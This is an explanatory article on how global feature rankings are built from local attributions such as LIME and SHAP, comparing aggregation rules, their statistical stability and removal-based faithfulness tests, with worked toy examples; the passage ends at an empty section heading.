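# Testing whether global explanations built from local ones represent how features affect a model's predictions and performance

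## What does a global explanation built from local ones claim?

A machine learning model is a rule, learned from data, that turns a set of inputs into a prediction. These inputs, called features, may be the columns of a table, the words of a text, or the units of a network's internal representation. A large model may combine thousands of features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the rule, so researchers have developed methods that score how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. A set of these scores, one per feature, is a local explanation. To describe the model more broadly, users often compute local explanations for many examples, combine the scores into one number per feature, and rank the features by that number. They then read this global ranking as an account of how the model works. Several kinds of test can check whether that reading is right, but they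 do not all check the same thing.

For example, the Adult dataset, a standard test case drawn from the 1994 US Census, describes each person by features such as age, education, marital status and hours worked per week. The task is to predict whether that person earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. A model f takes one person's features x and returns a number f(x), such as the probability of a high income. The dataset also contains the true answer y, called the label. A loss function compares f(x) with y and returns a number that grows with the error; squared loss, (f(x) − y)², is a common choice. Training searches for a model with a low average loss.

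A prediction and its loss are different quantities. Anyone with access to the model can change a person's age in the input and see how f(x) changes without knowing the label y, but they need y to tell whether the original age made the prediction better or worse.

### Explaining one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain a model's prediction for an internet newsgroup post, for example, LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the original model's outputs from which words are present, using only a small number of words and giving more weight to copies closer to the original post. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. LIME is based on the idea that a model may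 be far too complicated for a linear formula overall but still be roughly linear near one input.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained individual predictions of a classifier that sorted posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with the most weight in the explanation were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A local explanation can therefore reveal a problem that held-out accuracy doesn't. But Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that an explanation that is faithful to the model near one input is not necessarily faithful overall, because a feature that matters in general may not matter for a particular post, and vice versa.

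The other widely used method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are one prediction. Let v(S) stand for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are available. Adding feature i to that set changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the feature's marginal contribution. The trouble is that this contribution depends on which features are already in S. The Shapley value averages over all the possibilities:

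$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features are put in random order. The scores for one example add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only method whose scores add up in this way, are zero for absent features, and never fall when a feature's contributions rise or stay the same. Computing the scores exactly can take a lot of computation because thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so practical versions sample subsets or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

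Most models cannot run with an input missing, so v(S) also requires a decision about what values to use for the missing features. Marginal replacement draws them from the data without regard to the other features, while conditional replacement draws values that are plausible given the remaining features. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) note in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that marginal replacement is more common in practice because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they can produce different scores for the same model and input.

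A case with two features can be worked by hand. Take a toy model that predicts income, in thousands of dollars, from whether a person has a degree (x₁ = 1 or 0) and whether the person works full time (x₂ = 1 or 0):

f(x₁, x₂) = 20 + 10x₁ + 20x₁x₂

Anyone without a degree gets a prediction of 20. People with a degree get 30 if they work part time and 50 if they work full time. The last term is an interaction because full-time work raises the prediction only for people with a degree. Suppose half of the people have a degree, half work full time, and the two are independent. Both ways of filling gaps then give the same answer.

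Consider someone with a degree and a full-time job. With neither feature known, the expected output is the average prediction, v(∅) = 30. Knowing only the degree gives (30 + 50)/2 = 40. Knowing only the full-time job gives (20 + 50)/2 = 35. Knowing both gives 50. With two features there are only two orders of arrival, and each has weight one half:

- Degree: ½[(40 − 30) + (50 − 35)] = 12.5
- Full-time work: ½[(35 − 30) + (50 − 40)] = 7.5

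The scores sum to 20, which is the gap between the model's prediction of 50 for this person and the average of 30. Repeating the arithmetic for the other three kinds of people completes the table.

| Person | Prediction | Score for degree | Score for full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, full time | 50 | +12.5 | +7.5 |
| Degree, part time | 30 | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| No degree, full time | 20 | −12.5 | +2.5 |
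| No degree, part time | 20 | −7.5 | −2.5 |

In the third row, full-time work has a score of +2.5, even though switching from full-time to part-time work would leave the prediction at 20 for a person without a degree. The score is correct because the Shapley average includes the case in which it is not yet known whether the person has a degree, and in that case learning that they work full time raises the expected output. A SHAP score therefore doesn't measure how a person's prediction would change if one feature changed, though people often read it that way.

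### From a table of scores to one bar per feature

Explaining every example in a dataset produces a table like the one above, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. An aggregation function collapses each column into a single number. Taking the plain average would be useless here: both columns sum to zero, because scores above and below the average prediction cancel. The usual remedy is to drop the signs first. The resulting quantity, mean absolute SHAP, is

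$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|$$

where φⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the score of feature j for example k, and n is the number of examples. In the toy case it is 10 for the degree and 5 for full-time work, so the degree comes first.

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's SHAP value as its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, w(x − E[x]). Its mean absolute SHAP is therefore the size of the weight times the feature's average distance from its mean. A feature with a large weight will get a short bar if it hardly varies among the people in the dataset. The bar depends on the data as well as the model, so the same model can have a different feature ranking in a different population.

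Other aggregation functions exist, including the one introduced with LIME, which takes the square root of a feature's summed absolute scores. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out that local methods compute scores separately for each example, so any rule for combining them relies on assumptions about how they compare.

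In practice, most people never make the choice. According to the documentation of SHAP's *bar plot*, passing a table of scores to the plotting function produces a chart of mean absolute values, with at most ten bars by default. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues describe such rankings, which the InterpretML toolkit also offers, as makeshift because local methods were not designed to give a global view. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed ten developers who had experience with interpretability tools. The interviews were not specifically about global rankings, but all ten developers used them in their work to check that a model relied on sensible features, to choose features for closer study, or to tell other people what a model had learned. Several knew that the average could mislead. One called ranking features a somewhat arbitrary exercise that was still worth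 doing as a check. Ten interviews cannot establish how common the practice is, but scientific publications also suggest that it is common.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected examples from medicine, environmental science and the physical sciences. One study used mean absolute SHAP to select the top 20 of 48 variables in a model of physiological age, and another used it to choose 4 of 32 features of wastewater treatment plants to examine more closely. A third, which predicted alcohol misuse from brain images, counted a feature as significant if its score was at least twice the average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that scientists often mention discarding low-scoring features but are careful about actually doing it.

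Recent papers still present global explanations as rankings of features. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP, and the explanation was usually a global ranking with no link to a treatment decision. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) averaged absolute SHAP values over held-out test data for three models and combined the results into a consensus ranking. *φ-Table* (2025), which proposes a fuller statistical summary, also describes a ranking by size of attribution as the common format for global reports.

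### Four readings of the same chart

Some papers state explicitly what such a chart is meant to show. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes SHAP as combining many local explanations to represent "global structure" and overall model behaviour. That is a claim about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Faithfulness is different from plausibility. A ranking of sepsis predictors with age and lactate at the top will look right to a doctor whether or not the model depends on them. The explanation that picked out "Posting" was informative because it looked absurd.

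One way to test faithfulness is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one input, and found that LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence about local explanations of simple models, but it doesn't show what happens when the scores are added up. There is also no single standard of faithfulness that applies to all methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods that disagree may each be right by their own definitions, so it makes little sense to ask whether a ranking is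 faithful until someone has specified what it is supposed to represent.

A reader of the bar chart could reasonably conclude that the top features change the predictions most, that they make the model accurate, that the bottom features can be ignored, or that the chart describes how the model works for everyone. Each of these claims needs its own test.

The belief about predictions is the closest to what mean absolute SHAP measures. It is a claim of prediction importance, meaning how much the output depends on a feature, whether or not that makes the output more accurate. We can check it by replacing the feature with random values and measuring how far the predictions move. In the toy model, drawing the degree at random for each person moves the prediction by 10 on average, and drawing full-time work at random moves it by 5. These happen to equal the two global scores, but they may not match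 when there are more features or when features depend on each other, so the check is worth running.

Performance importance is how much a feature lowers or raises the model's error, and it can't be determined from predictions alone. Suppose the four people in the toy table have true incomes equal to their predictions. The model then has a squared loss of zero, while a constant guess of 30 has an average loss of 150, so the two features together reduce the loss by 150. If all four people instead earn 30, the constant guess has zero loss and the model has an average loss of 150, so the features increase the loss by 150. Mean absolute SHAP is 10 and 5 for the two features in both cases, because its calculation doesn't use the true incomes.

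In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) define the predictive power of a set of features in this way, as the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the model when it has those features. They compare fifteen importance measures and list mean absolute SHAP among those whose scores do not relate to gains in performance. They describe using it for global importance as heuristic. Their own method applies the Shapley formula to the loss instead of the prediction. The textbook mlr3book makes the same distinction in *Model Interpretation*, where it groups Shapley values with methods based on predictions, and permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does after someone shuffles a feature, with methods based on performance.

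The features that move a good model's predictions are often the ones that improve its performance, because training keeps the dependences that lower the loss. But a feature that helps on data like the training data can hurt on other data. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the newsgroup classifier after removing many of the words that they judged would not generalise. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.6% on held-out newsgroup posts, but rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on a fresh collection of web pages about religion and atheism.

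Ignoring the features with short bars means inferring from a low average score that the model does not use them. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP score is zero at every point in the data. Their example is artificial, but it shows that a low score alone does not justify dropping a feature.

The chart also may not hold for everyone. In the toy model, full-time work has a global score of 5, but switching it changes the prediction by 20 for people with a degree and not at all for people without one, so the score describes neither group. Okeson and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a model trained on the Adult dataset. Capital gain, the profit from selling assets, ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73, but was among the three highest-scoring features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week scored only 0.43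 but was among the top three for 34%. The SHAP package can show differences that the average hides, by drawing separate bars for men and women or by letting a decision tree choose the groups. For the census data, asking for two groups splits people into those with low and those with high capital gain.

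## How does the way local scores are combined change the ranking?

Mean absolute SHAP weights every example equally, which is a natural choice for a table like the census data, where everyone has an age and a marital status. In text, most features are absent from most examples, because a review contains a few dozen of the many thousands of words in a collection. Anyone who combines scores for words therefore has to decide whether a word should rank high because it occurs often or because it has a large effect where it occurs.

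### Common words and rare words

Let W_ij be the attribution score of feature j in example i. The aggregation function that came with LIME is

$$I_j^{\text{LIME}} = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to give more importance to features that help explain many examples. They used these importances to choose a few explanations to show a user, adding one example at a time according to how much new importance its explanation would cover. The square root can affect that choice because it narrows the gaps between the importances that the algorithm adds up. It doesn't change the ranking of features, since a larger sum always has a larger square root. Dividing the sum by the number of examples, as mean absolute SHAP does, doesn't change the ranking either, so the two rules produce the same ranking from the same table of scores.

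Van der Linden and colleagues proposed dividing by the number of examples in which the feature has a score at all:

$$I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i : W_{ij} \neq 0\}}$$

The way local scores are combined changes the ranking. For example, in a classifier of customer reviews, the word "the" might score 0.01 in each of 1,000 documents, "refund" 0.40 in each of 10, and "heirloom" 0.60 in the only document where it occurs.

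| Word | Documents | Score in each | Sum | Square root of sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.01 |
| refund | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| heirloom | 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The square-root sum ranks "the" first, and the average ranks "heirloom" first. Neither ranks "refund" first, though it is probably the most useful word for someone who wants to know what the classifier learned. Both rankings are calculated correctly. If the scores of 0.01 are real, "the" changes the predictions more overall than "refund" does. The average measures a word's effect in the documents that contain it, and for "heirloom" it is based on a single document.

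Van der Linden and colleagues stated the three assumptions behind these rules, A1 to A3. A1 is that features with larger scores have larger effects on the predictions. This is reasonable within one document but less so between documents. LIME's scores for a document add up to roughly the model's output, so their size depends on how many words the explanation includes and how high the prediction is. A score of 0.10 might be the largest in a long explanation and the smallest in a short one.

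LIME's rule assumes A2, that more frequent features have larger effects. This is doubtful because words such as "the" and "and" are frequent but may have little effect. Averaging doesn't require A2, but it assumes A3, that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. The word "base" might determine the prediction for a post about baseball and have almost no effect on the prediction for a post about electronics, in which case the electronics posts would lower its average. All the rules that van der Linden and colleagues proposed assume A1.

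A LIME explanation usually includes only a limited number of words and gives the others a score of zero. The average leaves out these zeros, so a word that occurs in 100 documents but enters the explanation of only one, with a score of 0.60, has an average of 0.60 rather than 0.006.

### Allowing for classes and for noise

A third rule from van der Linden and colleagues lowers the importance of words whose scores are spread over many classes. For each class c, it computes the square-root sum over the documents that the model put in that class, then divides by the total over all classes to get a share, p_cj. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly they are spread:

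$$H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$$

Entropy is zero when all of a word's importance lies in one class and highest when every class has an equal share. The "homogeneity-weighted" importance rescales the entropy to run from 0 to 1 over the vocabulary and uses it as a discount:

$$I_j^{H} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

Suppose the review classifier has two classes, complaints and everything else. If the importance of "the" is split evenly between them and the other two words occur only in complaints, the score for "the" falls to 0. "Refund" stays at 2.00 and "heirloom" at 0.77, so "refund" now ranks first.

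This rule is based on an unstated assumption that an important feature points to one class. "Not" can turn praise into criticism or the reverse, so a sentiment model might depend on it heavily in both classes, and the rule would discount it for that. The rescaling also means that the word with the most evenly spread importance always scores exactly zero, however large its effects. Still, both alternatives did better than LIME's rule when van der Linden and colleagues deleted words in the order of each ranking.

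*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) uses Anchor, a method whose local explanations are yes-or-no judgements. A word is an anchor if the model is very likely to keep its prediction when that word stays in place and a language model randomly replaces other words. Within one predicted class, let A⁺ be the number of times a word occurs as an anchor and A⁻ the number of times it occurs without being one. LIME's rule then becomes √A⁺, and the average becomes A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻). The average gives the highest possible score to a word that occurs only once, if it is an anchor in that occurrence.

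Both biases appear in Mor and colleagues' word lists for a spam detector trained on Amazon toy reviews. For reviews in the non-spam class, the top four words were "not", "but", "it" and "the" under the square-root rule, and "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" under the average. Weighting by entropy helped little because few words were anchors in more than one class.

Their own rule treats some anchors as mistakes. They assume that a fraction α of anchors are genuine and that the rest fall on words in proportion to how common those words are among non-anchors. The word probabilities that make the observed documents most likely then give each word w the score

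$$\tilde q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}$$

Some of these scores can be negative, so a smoothing step makes them valid probabilities without changing the order.

The same three words illustrate this, with counts in place of scores. Suppose there are 200 anchors and 10,000 non-anchors. "The" is an anchor in 10 of its 1,000 occurrences, "refund" in 8 of 10, and "heirloom" in its only one. "The" ranks first by number of anchors and "heirloom" ranks first by average, as before. With α = 0.5, the value that Mor and colleagues used, 100 of the anchors are mistakes. "The" makes up 9.9% of non-anchors, so 9.9 of its anchors should be mistakes. It has 10, only 0.1 more than that, so its score is 0.001. "Refund" scores 0.080 and "heirloom" 0.010, which puts "refund" first.

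On real data, the rule removed many of the uninformative words from the top of the ranking. For a model that classifies the sentiment of coronavirus tweets, "corona" fell from the top twenty words for the positive class under the square-root rule to below 750th place. But "it" and "would" were still in the top ten for the toy reviews. The rule also requires someone to choose α, and it assumes that Anchor's mistakes fall on words in proportion to their frequency. If Anchor tends to go wrong on particular words, those words will look important.

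### What disappears with the signs

All of these rules ignore whether a score is positive or negative. If we replace the toy income model's prediction f with 70 − f, people with a degree and a full-time job get the lowest prediction, 20, and people without a degree get the highest, 50. Every SHAP score changes sign, but the two bars stay at 10 and 5, so the chart doesn't show whether a degree raises or lowers predicted income.

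Dropping the signs also stops random errors from cancelling. LIME and the faster versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so a feature with no effect may get a small positive score for one example and a small negative one for the next. As the number of examples grows, the plain average of those scores approaches zero, but the average absolute score settles at about 0.8σ if the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mor and colleagues similarly note that adding up noisy scores can give words like "the" a high total because they occur so often.

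### What a mean hides about small groups

Suppose one feature raises the prediction by 1 for half of the people and lowers it by 1 for the other half. Another raises it by 100 for one person in a hundred and leaves it unchanged for everyone else. Both have a mean absolute score of 1. Okeson and colleagues compared this mean with three other statistics that can distinguish such features.

The range is the highest signed score minus the lowest. In the example, it is 2 for the first feature and 100 for the second. It highlights features that matter a lot to a few people, but a single strange record can inflate it. The "typical range" runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead. It is 2 for the first feature and 0 for the second, because the affected group is too small to reach the 95th percentile. This ranking can therefore completely miss a feature that matters only to a very small minority.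 The last statistic is how often a feature has one of the three largest absolute scores for a person. This statistic showed that capital gain matters only to a minority of people in the census model. It uses only the order of scores within each person, so it doesn't need A1 to hold between people, but it counts a feature that dominates a prediction the same as one that barely ranks third.

In the census model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Okeson and colleagues also trained a model of the risk of death on NHANES, a US health survey that followed its participants over time. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count ranked high by typical range. The white cell count probably matters for a sizeable group of people, while the red cell count may have a large range only because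 of outliers. Finding out whether those outliers are errors or very sick people would require checking the individual records.

Several of the ten developers in the preliminary interviews had already complained that the mean undervalues rare features with a large influence, and that it was hard to tell colleagues anything about a model beyond what the bar chart shows. Seven developers returned for a second study. Each saw a notebook with the usual SHAP bar chart, then another that added charts for the three other statistics. Four examined the census model, and the three who worked most with medical data examined the health model. After each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside machine learning, and what they would do next to debug it.

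Five of the seven participants looked for features that the charts ranked differently. One of them found that outliers had pushed capital gain into the top three by mean absolute SHAP. Another looked into the high rank of diastolic blood pressure and found patients with implausible recorded values below 20. Three participants, including two of those five, put more trust in features that ranked high on every chart. Overall, the participants became less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. Several doubted that they would have time for four charts in their ordinary work.

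Seven people, all familiar with the tools, took part for about an hour each. Everyone saw the single chart first, so some of their changes of mind may have come from looking at the same model for longer. The study didn't measure whether the revised descriptions were more accurate. It is still persuasive because most participants based their account of the model on a few features at the top of the bar chart, even though the first notebook already contained plots of every individual score.

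### When is the order of two features settled?

Explaining every example can be slow. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the released version of Anchor on 10,000 documents. People therefore often explain only a sample, and a different sample might give a different ranking.

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) trained a model to predict demand for shared bicycles and repeatedly ranked its features from random samples of 50 observations. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and another, with the month and whether it was a working day swapped, in 29.1%. Someone who saw only one ranking could not tell that the order depended on the sample.

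To test whether feature i really ranks above feature j, Neuhof and Benjamini compute the difference between the two absolute scores for each example. If d̄ is the average difference, s_d its standard deviation and n the number of examples, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

In the toy income model, the differences between degree and full-time work for the four kinds of people are 5, 0, 10 and 5, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. For a random sample of ten people, t would be around 4.5, well above the threshold of about 1.8 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Ten people are enough because the gap is large. If the gap were half as big, the same t would require four times as many people.

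Ranking 20 features involves comparing 190 pairs, so some differences would pass an ordinary significance test by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini use a stricter test that keeps the chance of even one wrong ordering below a chosen level, then turn the results into a range of possible ranks for each feature. If a feature in a chart of ten is reliably below five others and reliably above three, it must be sixth or seventh. In simulations, the ranges contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%, so they were wider than necessary.

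Neuhof and Benjamini found, however, that the guarantee can fail for scores with a very long tail, such as those of a feature that matters to one person in a hundred. A random sample of 50 people has about a 60% chance of including nobody from that group. The feature would then score zero in every row, with no variation to indicate a problem, and the test could place it, with high confidence, below features that matter less. These rankings are therefore least trustworthy for the same small groups that the mean already obscures.

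Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, get more out of the same data by testing fewer claims. They check whether the feature in first place belongs there, then the one in second place, and stop at the first failure. A feature can come first partly through luck, so their test takes into account that it was chosen because it came first. When the runner-up is its closest rival, the test reduces to a familiar comparison of two averages, which gives an estimate of the number of samples needed:

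$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

Here α is the accepted error rate, z is the corresponding point of the normal distribution (1.96 for 5%), the φ̂ terms are the two estimated scores, and the σ terms are the standard deviations of single samples. With standard deviations of 0.3, settling the order takes about 1,730 samples if the gap between the scores is 0.02, and about 6,900 if it is 0.01. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which the paired test doesn't require. This assumption often won't hold for mean absolute SHAP, because both averages come from the same examples.

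Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method on SHAP explanations of single predictions, where the uncertainty comes from sampling subsets of features. On five datasets, its error rate never exceeded the chosen level. On one of them, German Credit, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. The local scores that go into a global average can therefore be quite uncertain.

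*φ-Table*, however, compared rankings from 50, 100 and 300 observations with a reference ranking from up to 600, and found that they were already stable at the small sizes. This is compatible with the bicycle result, because measures of overall agreement barely change when two adjacent features swap places. Whether a swap matters depends on how the chart will be used. For someone studying the top five features, the order within the five is unimportant, but the gap between fifth and sixth place needs checking.

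Two papers offer simpler guarantees. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves that two independent scores will be ranked correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if the sum of their variances is at most ε times the squared gap between their means. For 95% confidence, the gap has to be about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between the scores. If the errors were normal, 1.6 times would be enough, but the larger gap works for any distribution. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which deals with uncertainty in a decision tree's output values, suggests ranking features in tiers. If the order of two features is uncertain but both are reliably above a third, the chart can show them as tied for first.

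### Training the model again

A larger sample settles the ranking for only one trained model. Training again on the same data with a different random seed can produce an equally accurate model that ranks the features differently. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked the features of 100 models of credit card default. The top of the ranking was stable, with one feature first in 96 models and second in the other four. Parts of the middle varied widely, and a feature about repayment status took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The paper concludes that the rankings are consistent because a statistical test rules out random ordering, but rankings can pass that test even when some features' ranks vary this much.

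Correlated features are a common cause of unstable rankings. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They trace the problem in gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, to the first tree. If two features carry much the same information, whichever one the first tree happens to use gets most of the credit, and later trees have little left to assign to the other. In their idealised version of gradient boosting, the favoured feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, the favoured feature scores about 2.8 times as high as the other, even though the two are equally informative.

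Caraker and colleagues also proved that if two equally good models put features A and B in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same for both models and doesn't allow ties must be wrong about one of them. The ranking must therefore either change with the model or allow ties. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which brought reversals below 1%, and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable.

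Whether averaging rankings over several models is an improvement depends on the question. A bank that has to account for the model it uses needs the ranking for that model, because the average over 25 others may misdescribe it. A scientist who wants to know which features matter in a disease has little use for a single model's ranking if it changes with the random seed.

For the scientist, even an average over many models may be wrong, because all of them could share the same errors. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP of the true relationship between features and outcome, which any trained model only approximates. Averaging a trained model's scores carries its errors into the result, and they generally shrink too slowly for an ordinary confidence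 interval to be valid. Whitehouse and colleagues add terms that cancel the main part of this error. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at zero, where the scores of everyone unaffected by the feature lie, so they replace |φ| with the smooth curve |φ| tanh(β|φ|) and let β grow with the sample size, which brings the curve closer to |φ|. The interval covers one feature's score at a time, so it doesn't directly settle which of two features ranks higher. And because it concerns the true relationship, a feature can have a score well above zero even if the model in use ignores it.

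## Do predictions change most when the top-ranked features are removed?

If a feature matters to a model's predictions, deleting it should change them, and deleting the top-ranked features should change them more than deleting the same number of lower-ranked ones. Removal tests check whether this happens. Researchers can use them to choose between two rankings for the same model, such as one that puts "the" first and one that puts "heirloom" first, without relying on which looks more sensible.

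### Deleting the most important parts first

The most common score for a removal test is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to evaluate heatmaps, which are local explanations that score each part of an image. They replaced the pixels in the highest-scoring region with random values and measured how far the network's output for the originally predicted class fell. They then repeated this with the next-highest region, leaving earlier replacements in place, until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. If the heatmap is good, the output falls quickly, so the area above the curve of output against regions replaced is large.

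Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three collections. As a baseline, they also scrambled regions in random order, because a network's output may fall no matter which regions are scrambled. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three. Heatmaps based on how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel did worse than random order on one collection.

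The test needs no labels, because it follows the class that the network predicted, right or wrong. It therefore measures prediction importance.

### Using one ranking for all documents

Every heatmap gives its own order of deletion for its own image. Van der Linden and colleagues adapted the test to a global ranking of words, which has to serve for every document. The procedure for one document is:

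1. Record the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts.
2. Put the document's words in the order of the global ranking, skipping any ranked words that the document doesn't contain.
3. Delete the highest-ranked word, run the model on the remaining text, and record the new probability of the same class.
4. Delete the next word as well, and continue until K words are gone.

The score is the average fall in probability over all the steps and all the documents:

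$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{global}}(K) = \frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ f(x_i^{(0)}) - f(x_i^{(k)}) \right] \right\rangle_{i}$$

Here x_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is document i without its k highest-ranked words, f is the probability of the class predicted for the full document, and the angle brackets stand for the average over the test set. The k = 0 term is always zero but counts as one of the K + 1 steps.

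Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being a complaint. Deleting three words in the order given by one ranking lowers the probability to 0.60, then 0.50, then 0.45. The score is the average fall from 0.90, including the fall of 0 before any deletion, so it is (0 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.45)/4 = 0.2875. A second ranking orders the same words differently and gives probabilities of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.45, for a score of (0 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.45)/4 = 0.1425. Both end at 0.45 because the same words are gone, but the first ranking scores about twice as high because it puts the most influential word first.

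Computing the score for each value of K gives a curve:

| Words deleted (K) | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.2875 | 0.1425 |

Van der Linden and colleagues judged these curves by their height and their initial slope, because two rankings can produce the same height in different ways. In a longer review, deleting words in one ranking's order might remove a word that strongly affects the prediction, then two that have no effect, giving predictions of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60. Another ranking's order might remove different words and give 0.80, 0.55 and 0.45. Both rankings score 0.225 at K = 3, although the first is better for identifying the top word and the second for identifying the top three. The initial slope matters most to someone who reads only the first few bars of a chart. For short texts, it is also the more informative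 part of the curve, since every ranking has the same effect once all the words are deleted.

The test uses only the order of the words, so it cannot detect a score that is twice as large as it should be unless the error changes the order. It also compares only words that occur in the same document, so ranking "heirloom" above "refund" doesn't affect the result if no review contains both. A rare word with an unreliable score can therefore be at the top of the global ranking without harming the result much.

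### The first comparison of aggregation functions

Van der Linden and colleagues used this test to compare LIME's rule with the average and the entropy-weighted rule. They used an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in sequence, to classify 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It was right about 85% of the time. They also used a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, to sort about 20,000 posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection by topic. It was right about 75% of the time. For each model, they computed LIME explanations on a separate test set, combined them using each of the three rules, and deleted up to 20 words per sentence or 50 per post. As a baseline, they deleted words at random and averaged the results of five runs.

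LIME's rule scored only slightly higher than random deletion on both tasks, and its curves started no more steeply. This would be expected if its ranking begins with words like "the" and "and", since random deletion also removes mostly common words. Both alternatives, the average and entropy weighting, had higher curves that started much more steeply. The average did slightly better on the review sentences, and entropy weighting did better on the newsgroup posts.

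Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains this difference. With two classes, a word's score shows its effect on both, because whatever supports one counts against the other, but with 20 classes it shows only the effect on the predicted class. The average therefore penalises words that matter for only one topic, while entropy weighting favours them. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in model, text length and amount of data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

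The evidence is limited. It consists of curves for two small models, without a table of values, and only the random baseline came from repeated runs. The gap between LIME's rule and the alternatives is still informative, because all three started from the same local scores and the same model and differed only in the order in which they deleted features.

Van der Linden and colleagues also write that the first words deleted under LIME's rule affected the models' "predictions and performance" no more than average. But their score measures only probabilities, not performance. The convolutional network misclassified about a quarter of the posts. For those posts, lowering the probability of the predicted class moves the model away from a mistake, yet the test counts this as a success for the ranking, just as it does when the predicted class is correct.

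### Words that lower the predicted probability

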